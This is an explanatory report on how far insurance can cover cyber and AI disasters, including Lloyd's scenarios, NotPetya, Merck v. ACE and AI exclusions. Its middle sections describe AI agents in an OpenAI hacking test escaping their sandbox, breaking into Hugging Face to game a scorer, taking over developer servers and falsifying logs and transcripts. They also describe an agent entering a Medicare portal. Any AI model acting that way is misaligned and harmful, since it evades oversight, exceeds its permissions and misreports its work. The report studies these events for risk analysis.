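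Very little of the money comes from whoever was at fault. Regulation largely protects American utilities from lawsuits by customers who lose power. The power companies sue the makers of the generators, control systems and security software. Lloyd's assumed that they would recover about 90% of what they claimed, even from software companies whose contracts disclaimed liability. They could also sue an AI developer whose model ran or protected a control room. If the attackers had merely used the developer's model, the power companies would have to prove that the attack would have failed without it, as victims of an AI-aided weapon must.

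### Why published estimates differ

Lloyd's (2023) later estimated a much larger loss, $3.5 trillion in worldwide output over five years, from a cyberattack on a major financial payments system. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion of that, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. The announcement gives no estimate of insured losses. Cyber insurance premiums were just over $9 billion in the previous year, so cyber insurers could have paid only a tiny fraction of the total loss.

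The $3.5 trillion is also a weighted average over three versions of the attack, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Lloyd's gave them probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%, so the mildest version has 84% of the weight. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $140 billion, one twenty-fifth of the $3.5 trillion.

The announcement's probabilities are ambiguous. It describes 3.32% as the chance over the next five years but also labels it "1 in 30-year", which would normally mean 3.32% every year. A 3.32% chance over five years is about 1 in 150 a year, so an underwriter who took the wrong reading would misjudge the annual probability by a factor of about five, before accounting for any other uncertainty.

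Loss estimates also differ in whether they come from scenarios that experts invent or from models that estimate how often many kinds of event happen. Lloyd's acknowledged that its scenarios involve attacks "which have never been seen", as The Record reported in *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk-modeling firm CyberCube, instead estimated average yearly losses for several classes of event. The most expensive, a widespread loss of data from a leading operating system provider, could cost insurers up to $23.8 billion.

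That is close to the $21.4 billion for the mildest blackout, but the two losses would fall largely on different insurers. The 2019 study counted only stand-alone cyber policies in the United States, while most of the blackout claims fall on property and liability policies. An insurer that sells all three types would have to plan for both losses.

| Event | Kind of estimate | Economic loss | Insured loss |
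|---|---|---|---|
| US blackout, S1 to X1 | Invented scenario, all kinds of policy | $243 billion to $1,024 billion over five years | $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion |
| Payments attack | Invented scenario | $3.5 trillion over five years | None given |
| Operating system data loss | Risk model, US cyber policies only | None given | Up to $23.8 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Real event | $10 billion | Above $3 billion |
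| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Real event | $5.4 billion, Fortune 500 companies only | $400 million to $1.5 billion |

### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost insurers

NotPetya was malicious software that spread through corporate networks in June 2017, scrambled their data and demanded a ransom. It cost the world economy about $10 billion and insurers more than $3 billion, according to Verisk's *Could NotPetya’s Tail Be Growing?*. WannaCry, another outbreak that year, cost the economy $4 billion but insurers only $50 million to $60 million. The insured share of a cyber disaster can therefore range from about 1% to 30%, depending on which companies it hits and what policies they hold.

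The drugmaker Merck accounted for much of NotPetya's insured loss, about $2 billion, as Evans reported in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* (2018). Only $250 million of that came from Merck's cyber policy, according to Artemis, a reinsurance news service. The other $1.75 billion came from property insurance. Across all victims, about 90% of the insured loss was silent cover.

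In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, with no attacker involved, crashed computers around the world, grounded planes and closed businesses for days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost about $5.4 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Billions in Damages From CrowdStrike Outage to Go Uninsured* (2024). Advisen reported that Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of that. CyberCube put the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, or 3% to 10% of the world's yearly cyber premiums, and said it could be the largest ever for policies that explicitly cover cyber risks. NotPetya cost insurers more in total, but largely through other kinds of policy.

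### Why profits so far prove little

Cyber insurers have not yet suffered catastrophic losses. Property insurers bore most of the cost of NotPetya, and Artemis explained that large retentions and low limits kept the CrowdStrike claims small. In 2019, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube described the results of stand-alone cyber insurance up to then as favorable.

Limits cap the payment under each policy, but not the number of policies that pay at once. If an insurer charges 0.5% of the limit each year for cyber cover, an event that used up the limits of one policy in 20 would cost it ten years of premiums. Ten profitable years without such an event could not show whether the insurer had charged enough for it. CyberCube said the CrowdStrike outage did not come close to the extreme scenarios insurers were modeling.

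Exclusions also protect these profits. Many cyber policies have an infrastructure exclusion, which removes losses from a failure of power, telecommunications or other basic services outside the policyholder's control. A bakery with such a policy could claim if criminals locked its computers, but not if they cut off the city's power. The wording and the list of services vary between insurers.

Cloud computing is the hardest case to classify. A policy might treat a cloud provider as infrastructure and exclude its failure, or treat it as a supplier. If it is a supplier, contingent business interruption cover could pay for the income lost when it fails. Policies also differ in whether they cover accidental system failures or only malicious attacks. Before the CrowdStrike claims arrived, CyberCube expected their total to depend heavily on these two distinctions. Both would also matter if an AI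 system managing a cloud service made a mistake.

### Merck v. ACE

Merck's insurers tried to avoid paying for its losses from the NotPetya cyberattack by calling the attack an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court set out the facts in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023).

Merck and other companies that did business in Ukraine used a Ukrainian accounting program called M.E. Doc. Attackers broke into the developer's systems and hid a back door in routine updates. On June 27, 2017, the NotPetya malware came through that back door. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and over 40,000 in the end, and stopped work in factories, laboratories and sales offices. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the largest oil producer.

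Merck had 26 property policies with combined limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million retention. They covered "all risks" that they did not exclude and defined physical damage to include the corruption of computer data. The insurance industry counted payments under these policies as silent cover because the policies were not cyber insurance, even though their wording on data corruption was explicit.

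Most of the insurers refused to pay in August 2018. Their policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very likely organized the attack. The insurers conceded that it might not have been "warlike" but argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will.

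Merck won in the trial court in December 2021. The judge pointed out that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common, sometimes with governments behind them, but had kept almost the same exclusion for years. Merck could therefore expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare.

Eight insurers appealed over their share of the cover, about $699 million, and lost in May 2023. The appeals court applied the usual rules that an insurer must prove an exclusion applies and that courts read exclusions narrowly. It held that the exclusion in this case required military action, and cited older cases in support. In one, a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it down, and the exclusion applied because the flare was part of a military operation. In another, hijackers blew up a Pan Am airliner, and the insurers had to pay.

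The court said that an attack on an accounting company with civilian customers did not meet the test, whether a government or a private group was behind it. It therefore did not decide whether Russia was responsible, and it declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

The insurers appealed to New Jersey's highest court, but the parties settled in January 2024, just before the hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) noted that a decision could have set a national precedent. The settlement terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

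The ruling still matters because many cyber policies sold outside Lloyd's have war exclusions with wording close to that used before the Second World War, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026). The firm warns that an English court might read such a clause differently.

### The exclusions that Lloyd's now requires

Lloyd's acted after the trial court's decision, without waiting for the appeal. In August 2022 it told its members that from March 2023 every stand-alone cyber policy must exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. Each policy must also exclude losses from war and set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible for an attack.

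Members wrote many clauses to meet these requirements. In *State backed cyber attack wordings*, Turk (2024) sorted them for Lloyd's and banned some. The strictest permitted clause excludes every state-backed cyberattack. Others exclude attacks that form part of a war, as well as peacetime attacks that significantly impair a state. Some of these still cover losses outside the impaired state, so a German factory might be able to claim for an attack that crippled the United States. Another version replaces the test of significant impairment with tests of whether a state responded with force and whether the attack had a broad effect on infrastructure.

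Since January 2025, the exclusion may no longer leave in place any cover for cyberattacks in a conventional war, even for losses outside the warring countries. Members can still sell that cover, but only by promising it explicitly.

No court has yet decided what "significant impairment" means. Simmons & Simmons thinks the phrase would cover attacks on infrastructure and international payment systems, but asks how long the impairment must last. A two-week blackout of New York and Washington would probably qualify. An outage that closed a country's largest supermarket chain for a month might be expensive without stopping the state from functioning.

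### When nobody knows who did it, or when an AI agent did

In the blackout scenario, investigators spend a year on the attack and never name the attackers. The Lloyd's exclusion might then fail in the kind of disaster Lloyd's wrote it for. If no government blames another state, the insurer itself has to prove that a state was involved, according to the law firm Mallesons in *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions*.

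If a state directed an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions), a court could treat the attack like any other state-backed attack, but if the agent caused the outage on nobody's orders, there would be no state to blame. Some exclusions depend on intent, on the system that failed or on the technology involved, regardless of who caused the outage. The table gives the likely result under each clause, though no court has tested any of them on an AI agent.

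| Exclusion | Attacker never identified | AI agent acting on nobody's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Older war exclusion, as in Merck's policies | Insurer probably pays, since it cannot show military action | Insurer probably pays |
| State-backed attack clause | Insurer pays unless it can prove a state's involvement | Insurer probably pays |
| CL 380, a standard clause against cyberattacks meant to cause harm | Insurer refuses if the attack was clearly malicious | Unclear, since an agent may cause harm that no person intended |
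| Infrastructure exclusion | Insurer refuses if the failed service is on the list | Insurer refuses if the failed service is on the list |
| Broad AI exclusion | Insurer pays unless it can show that AI was involved | Insurer probably refuses |

AI exclusions are the newest of these. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt them, though not all have put them into use. Phillips warns that a broad exclusion could let an insurer contest a claim merely because an AI tool played some part in the loss, even if human error was the main cause.

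A policy's definition of what it covers can matter as much as its exclusions. One clause in Merck's policies covered computer failures without physical damage only if they resulted from "a malicious act directed at" Merck. If an AI agent disabled a payment network while trying to complete a harmless task, the failure would probably not meet that condition, and the policyholder would have no claim under the clause even if no exclusion applied.

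Delay could harm even policyholders who eventually win their claims. Businesses need money within days of an outage, while the insurer may need months to establish the cause. Simmons & Simmons suggests that insurers may pay the immediate costs of responding to an attack and reserve the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

### How AI changes the price

The attackers in the blackout scenario needed hired experts and months of preparation, and they could reach vulnerable generators from only about a tenth of the control rooms they infected. Lloyd's argued in 2015 that such constraints limited how much harm a cyberattack could do. AI weakens these constraints. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article, argues that a shortage of skilled attackers used to keep the risk manageable, and that AI can now find and exploit flaws faster than organizations can fix them.

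The faster attackers can exploit a software flaw, the more policyholders could claim at once. Suppose 10,000 insured businesses use a program with a newly discovered flaw, and each day 5% of those still exposed install the fix. If attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, about 2,100 businesses are still exposed. If AI lets them do it in one day, 9,500 are still exposed, so more than four times as many could claim.

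For an insurer, the number of software flaws that AI finds matters less than how widely the flawed software is used. A thousand flaws in obscure programs could cost the insurer less than one flaw in a program that every policyholder uses.

A modest rise in probability can also greatly increase the capital an insurer must hold. If the worst blackout had a 1-in-300 chance each year, the European 1-in-200-year rule, applied to that risk alone, would require no capital for it. If cheaper attacks doubled the chance to 1 in 150, the rule would require capital for the insurers' whole $71.1 billion loss. The expected yearly loss would only double, from $237 million to $474 million.

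Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, so AI need not raise losses in the long run. Underwriters have little evidence for judging whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. In May 2026 Anthropic was restricting access to Claude Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws, to a small group of large technology companies. An underwriter outside that group could not test what the model could do to a policyholder's systems. Past claims would not help much either, because they come from attacks made with weaker tools. The article in Insurance Journal predicts that insurers will respond with higher premiums, closer checks on customers' security and wider exclusions.

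### Which losses insurers could cover

In the table, "partly insurable" means that insurers could pay up to a limit or for some causes only.

| Loss | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged generators and power companies' lost sales | Insurable | Each generator has a known value, and insurers can limit what they pay for it |
| Spoiled household food and canceled events | Insurable | Less than $1 billion even in the worst blackout |
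| Outage of one business's own computers | Insurable | Most such outages are unrelated to one another |
| Businesses' lost income in a blackout | Partly insurable | Claims grow quickly after the first weeks, and few small businesses have the cover |
| Customers' lost income in a cloud failure | Partly insurable | One provider's failure can affect many policyholders |
| Liability of software suppliers and AI developers | Partly insurable | Several defendants' insurers can share it, but victims' losses could far exceed the limits |
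| Long collapse of a major payments system | Uninsurable | Losses in the trillions, against cyber premiums of about $15 billion a year |
| State-backed attack that disables a country | Uninsurable | Insurers cannot spread the loss, and Lloyd's requires cyber policies to exclude it |
| Slower economic growth afterwards | Uninsurable | It belongs to no particular policyholder |

Businesses and households bear any losses that insurers don't cover, unless a government steps in. Lloyd's assumed that the US government would not declare the blackout in its scenario an act of war or terrorism, so no public insurance scheme would contribute. Even in the mildest variant, more than $220 billion of lost output would be uninsured.

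## AI agents outside their developer's control: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the break-in. The damage was far smaller than a regional blackout would cause, but we can use the case to check ordinary policy terms against a real event and to get some idea of how a larger loss might unfold.

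### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent had to attack a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some tasks may have no solution. The company ran the models without many of the safeguards its public products have, because it wanted to see the most the models could do.

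The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but many of those stuck on impossible tasks got past both restrictions. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

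Most of the agents already had the correct flag, worked out from public code. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to reject a flag obtained by cheating. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the break-in could not have improved their results. Some agents declined to join in, and one described the hacking as "clearly unethical".

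From July 10, the agents used login details already exposed online and then previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They copied some private data and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they also used accounts at four other online services. By July 19, they had taken control of a group of computers on OpenAI's own research network.

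Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, partly because they could not always tell harmful code from the harmless test code the agents had left behind. OpenAI's security team did not notice unusual activity until July 19. It began stopping the tests, linked them to the break-in the next day and made the link public on July 21.

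Only some of the costs are known. OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Forlini (2026) valued that time at $4 million to $15 million in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, though OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

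OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The agents acted against its intentions, and nobody at the company stopped them for more than a week. But OpenAI could apparently have shut them down as soon as it understood what they were doing. So a policy that defined loss of control as being unable to switch a system off might not cover an incident like this.

### Who has to answer for it

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered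 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works. It also wants the company to give up related profits, return improperly obtained money and pay $2,500 per violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total penalty would depend on how a judge counts violations. It would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted once, or $5 billion if the judge counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had relied on a misleading safety statement.

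Insurance could not cover either sum, because California's Insurance Code bars insurers from covering penalties or restitution in a suit that the attorney general brings under the Unfair Competition Law, the statute California is using here. The penalties would not reimburse Hugging Face either. The state's second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. That claim could lead to an expensive order to remove the danger, and whether a liability policy covers such an order is a separate dispute.

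In a similar case in June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent was on a test run about public spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, with no sign that it had reached patients' personal details. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that, according to the government, some of the files were not public.

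Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the prime minister complained to OpenAI about its slow disclosure, and that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls for a prosecution. A prosecution would punish OpenAI but would not lead to much of an insurance claim, because reading aggregate statistics does little measurable harm.

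The agent in the Medicare breach had been given a research question about medicines, not a hacking test, where attacking computers would at least have been close to its task. An insurer that charged extra only for hacking tests would not have charged extra for this agent.

The California case rests on allegations, and the Australian one is still under investigation. Forlini notes that a person who hacks another company commits a felony, but that the law is unclear on whether an agent is an extension of the company that runs it.

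### Which policies might pay

Courts have not yet ruled on how insurance applies to an autonomous agent. The table is an analysis based on common policy terms, which vary between insurers, not on actual claims.

| Policy | What it could pay for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cyber policy | Forensic specialists, rebuilt servers, lost income | The insurer may refuse to pay for security better than before |
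| Cyber policies of Hugging Face's customers | Legal advice and checks on exposed data | Most losses would be smaller than the retention |
| OpenAI's cyber policy, for its own losses | Investigating and repairing its own network | Its own staff and computers may not count as an extra expense |
| OpenAI's cyber policy, for its liability | Damages owed to Hugging Face | What OpenAI knew beforehand |
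| OpenAI's professional liability policy | Claims over faulty services to customers | The agents were in an internal test, and Hugging Face was not the customer |
| OpenAI's general liability policy | Injuries and damage to physical property | Data usually does not count as physical property |

Hugging Face has the simplest claim, since its own insurer would pay for the repairs no matter who was at fault. That insurer could then try to recover the money from OpenAI, whose liability insurer might have to pay.

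Payment in computing power could complicate an insurance claim. Liability insurers usually pay damages that their customer legally owes, and they expect to approve any settlement first. If OpenAI gave Hugging Face $100 million of processor time to repair the relationship, OpenAI's insurer could treat this as a gift.

General liability would become far more important if an agent disabled a hospital's equipment and patients died. Policies that predate AI exclusions may well pay for such deaths as silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent cover in cyber, professional and general liability policies. Insurers have begun to remove this cover, and *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes standard exclusions for generative AI that they can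 add to general liability policies.

### User, employee or intruder

For Hugging Face's insurer, the agents were intruders because they used other people's login details to enter systems without permission. Most cyber policies define a covered attack by what happened, such as unauthorized access, so it makes little difference that software carried it out instead of a human. If a policy required an attack by "a person", the insurer could argue that software does not qualify. Hugging Face could answer that courts tend to resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favor, as North Carolina's highest court did for restaurants after COVID-19.

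OpenAI's position is harder, because it started the agents itself. There are at least three ways to classify the agents, and the choice could change what OpenAI's insurer owes.

Many cyber policies cover sabotage by a rogue employee as long as senior managers had no part in it. An AI agent that takes over its developer's network resembles a rogue employee, but an insurer would probably succeed in arguing that it is not one, because these policies generally define an employee as a human being.

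OpenAI could instead describe its agents as users who exceeded their permissions. The company had let them install software packages from an internal service, but they used that service to do much more. Policies often treat users who exceed their permissions as unauthorized, which would help OpenAI claim for damage to its own network.

Cyber policies commonly exclude hacking by the policyholder, but normally only if it was deliberate. An insurer might try to apply this exclusion by treating the agents as OpenAI's tools, which would make the break-in OpenAI's own act. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, which weakens that argument.

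Ordinary businesses will face a different version of the problem. Suppose a shipping company gives an agent a valid password to tidy its customer database, and the agent deletes the database. Nobody broke in, and the agent had permission to make changes, so the company would probably have a claim only if its policy covered accidental system failures as well as attacks.

### Was it an accident if OpenAI had been warned?

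In late May, more than a month before the break-in, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. It fixed several weaknesses and restarted the hacking tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. The company had monitoring software that could have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it was not running the software on these tests.

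Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agreed, OpenAI would not necessarily lose its insurance cover. Liability insurance exists largely to pay for harm that a careful company would have foreseen and prevented. The standard American general liability policy excludes harm that the policyholder "expected or intended", but not all foreseeable harm. California's Insurance Code likewise bars cover for willful acts but not for negligence.

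Deciding whether an act was careless or willful can still be expensive. In 2022 a California appeals court applied the willful-act rule to a company that had to help pay for removing lead paint from homes. The court held that the insurers owed nothing because the company's predecessor had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing how harmful it was. That was also a public nuisance case. An insurer could compare OpenAI's decision to restart the tests with the paint company's conduct. OpenAI could reply that its security team believed it had fixed the problem, which is closer to carelessness than to willful harm.

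Coverage might depend heavily on whose knowledge counts under the policy. A corporation with thousands of employees nearly always has someone who saw the warning signs, so under many cyber policies only the knowledge of a few senior executives counts. An observation in May that never reached those executives would not defeat a claim in July under such a policy, but it might if every employee's knowledge counted.

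A warning also affects the next policy. A developer applying for cover must answer the insurer's questions truthfully, and a false answer can allow the insurer to cancel the policy retroactively. An underwriter who relied on 27 public incidents when there had been 80 would underestimate their frequency by a factor of about three. Since July 2026, no frontier developer can plausibly tell an insurer that such behavior is unheard of. Forlini reports that Anthropic found three similar cases when it searched its own records.

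### From one victim to thousands

A break-in at one company is close to what cyber insurers already handle. Even if Hugging Face's entire $100 million request were a valid claim, a $500 million policy could cover it. Small incidents are also common enough to count, which gives underwriters frequency data that they lack for most AI disasters.

Total losses could be much larger if copies of one model caused harm at many companies. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a faulty update could make agents at thousands of businesses behave badly in the same week. If 1,000 companies each lost $100 million, the total would be $100 billion, nearly seven times the world's annual cyber insurance premiums.

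The Hugging Face agents also influenced each other, which is a second source of correlation. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An insurer that tested agents separately and assumed they would fail independently could therefore badly underestimate the risk. Businesses increasingly let their agents deal with other companies' agents, so messages like this could spread from one policyholder to another.

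Reinsurance might not help even if the insurer had bought a lot of it. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims of $2 million each, and its reinsurer has agreed to pay losses above $50 million from any single event. If the faulty model counts as one event, the loss is $2 billion and the reinsurer owes $1.95 billion, up to its own limit. If each agent's failure is a separate event, none reaches $50 million and the reinsurer owes nothing. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to state in their contracts when separate AI losses count as a single event.

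They also advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models, since nobody can yet insure that accumulation. This would protect the insurers but remove cover for the very loss that could hit thousands of businesses together. The sudden loss of cover could do further damage. Trout and colleagues suggest that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in output if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew from the market. (Their contributors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the report argues for a larger AI insurance market.)

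### If control does not come back

People regained control in this case. Hugging Face contained the break-in, and OpenAI later stopped the tests and locked away the model that had driven the intrusion. A lasting loss of control would require agents to keep running after their developer tried to stop them, perhaps on computers the developer does not own.

The July records show parts of that path. The agents used one outside account to store data and another to relay their traffic, and they gained administrator access on their developer's own network. They also researched ways to falsify the logs of their actions. They were trying to pass a test, and the case is not evidence that they would have resisted being shut down. But if agents with another goal used the same methods to keep control of power networks, banks or communications, nobody could predict when the damage would end.

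Insurance depends on losses coming to an end. A business interruption policy pays for a fixed period, often a year, while the policyholder repairs the damage and reopens. In the blackout scenario Lloyd's published, engineers restore most of the power within four weeks, and insurers can add up the losses. If AI agents were still inside the control systems, repairs might fail repeatedly, and the same insurer could face new claims every month.

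The insurer's own assets would also be in danger, because insurers keep most of their money in bonds, shares and loans, whose value depends on a working economy. An insurer with $100 billion of assets that owes policyholders $85 billion has $15 billion of capital, so it could survive $10 billion of unexpected claims. If its investments also fell by 10%, it would lose another $10 billion and be unable to pay everyone. Its reinsurers would own many of the same investments, and it could not pay customers through a payment system that had stopped.

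A government could pay beyond the insurers' limits, as long as it could still collect taxes and borrow. A long loss of control over essential systems might undermine both. People would then need food, electricity and medical care, and an insurance payment would only give them money to compete for what remained.

In the extreme case of human extinction, compensation could not help the victims because no claimants or courts would be left. The prospect of paying damages would also do little to deter a developer, which cannot lose more than everything it owns, whether it kills a million people or everyone.

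Insurance could help only before a disaster, if premiums and inspections made developers more careful. Even then, the insurer's interests would differ from society's. An insurer with a $500 million limit would lose $500 million in a disaster that killed thousands, and nothing in one that left nobody to make a claim. Some lawyers therefore favor extra damages for near misses, which developers would have to pay while there are still people to receive the money.

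### Whether test results can support a price

Trout and colleagues propose using scores from AI evaluations in place of the claims history that underwriters lack. Cyber insurers already do something similar when a hired hacker tests a customer's defenses. Such scores are a reasonable way to compare risks. After the break-in, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. An underwriter could justify a lower premium for a developer that used such safeguards everywhere, including in its own laboratory.

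Turning a score into a yearly probability is much harder. If a tester runs 10,000 trials and sees no serious failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A company whose agents perform 100 million tasks a year could still have up to 30,000 serious failures a year. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials, and the trials would have to resemble the agents' real work.

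The July records may also be unreliable as evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. It had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that it relied heavily on AI systems to read them, and it said these systems were often unreliable. A claims investigator would face the same difficulty. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

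Testing can also create the danger it is meant to measure. The break-in happened during an evaluation, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. An insurer that demanded more of these tests could end up paying for more accidents. It would need to ask how the laboratory isolates and monitors the models, as well as how they score.

Good results may not last long either. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models and agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That supports a low premium for those models but is little evidence about their successors. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. An insurer would have to repeat its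 tests on each major new model before covering it, or write policies that ended when the developer introduced one.

### Where private cover stops

The verdicts in the table are judgments about what private insurers could sensibly offer, and a particular policy might pay less.

| Loss | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repairs after a break-in at one company | Insurable | It resembles existing cyber claims |
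| A developer's liability to one victim | Partly insurable | Cover may depend on what the developer knew |
| A developer's own delayed research | Partly insurable | A pause may be a choice, and its cost is hard to measure |
| State penalties and restitution in California's suit | Uninsurable | State law prohibits the cover |
| Harm to thousands of companies from one model | Partly insurable | Claims arrive together and could exceed insurers' capital |
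| Deaths and injuries caused by agents | Partly insurable | Life and health insurers could pay for small events but not for mass deaths |
| Lasting loss of control over essential systems | Uninsurable | The losses have no clear end, and insurers' assets fall too |
| Human extinction | Uninsurable | Nobody remains to pay or receive compensation |

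## The insurance AI developers can buy today

Frontier developers can buy insurance, but far less than a disaster could cost. OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times (cited in Insurance Journal, 2025). Another source put the figure significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI could lose in multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

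Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the prospectus for its public share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to a passage quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). After a catastrophe, individual insurers, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might not have enough capacity, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors who were warned find it harder to sue, so the passage is weak evidence that Anthropic tried to buy more cover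 and failed.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which EconoFact calls the largest copyright settlement in history, is stronger evidence of a shortage of insurance. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not pay all of it. The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover, even though the case involved no deaths or destroyed buildings.

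The main obstacle is the supply of cover, not its price. At the 6% to 10% of the limit that Trout reports for AI catastrophe cover, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or $50 million in less than seven hours. But Trout expects supply to run out not far above $500 million. Insurers have more capital than that, and CSIS points out that one large company can buy billions of dollars of cover in established lines such as property, but they are unwilling to commit that much to a single AI developer.

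### Small policies and wide exclusions

Policies written specifically for AI have even lower limits, at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. A broker would have to combine six to twelve of them to reach $300 million of coverage, and one disaster could exhaust them all.

Most of these products cover ordinary business failures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds, for example, that the reinsurer Munich Re focuses on AI systems that perform worse than promised, while the start-up Armilla and some Lloyd's insurers focus on false answers and wider liability. The paper treats its count of covered threats as an upper bound because the comparison relies on insurers' public statements, including marketing.

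Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Jergler describes three exclusions for generative AI published by Verisk, whose subsidiary drafts standard wordings for American insurers. The broadest removes a general liability policy's coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower one removes only coverage for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work.

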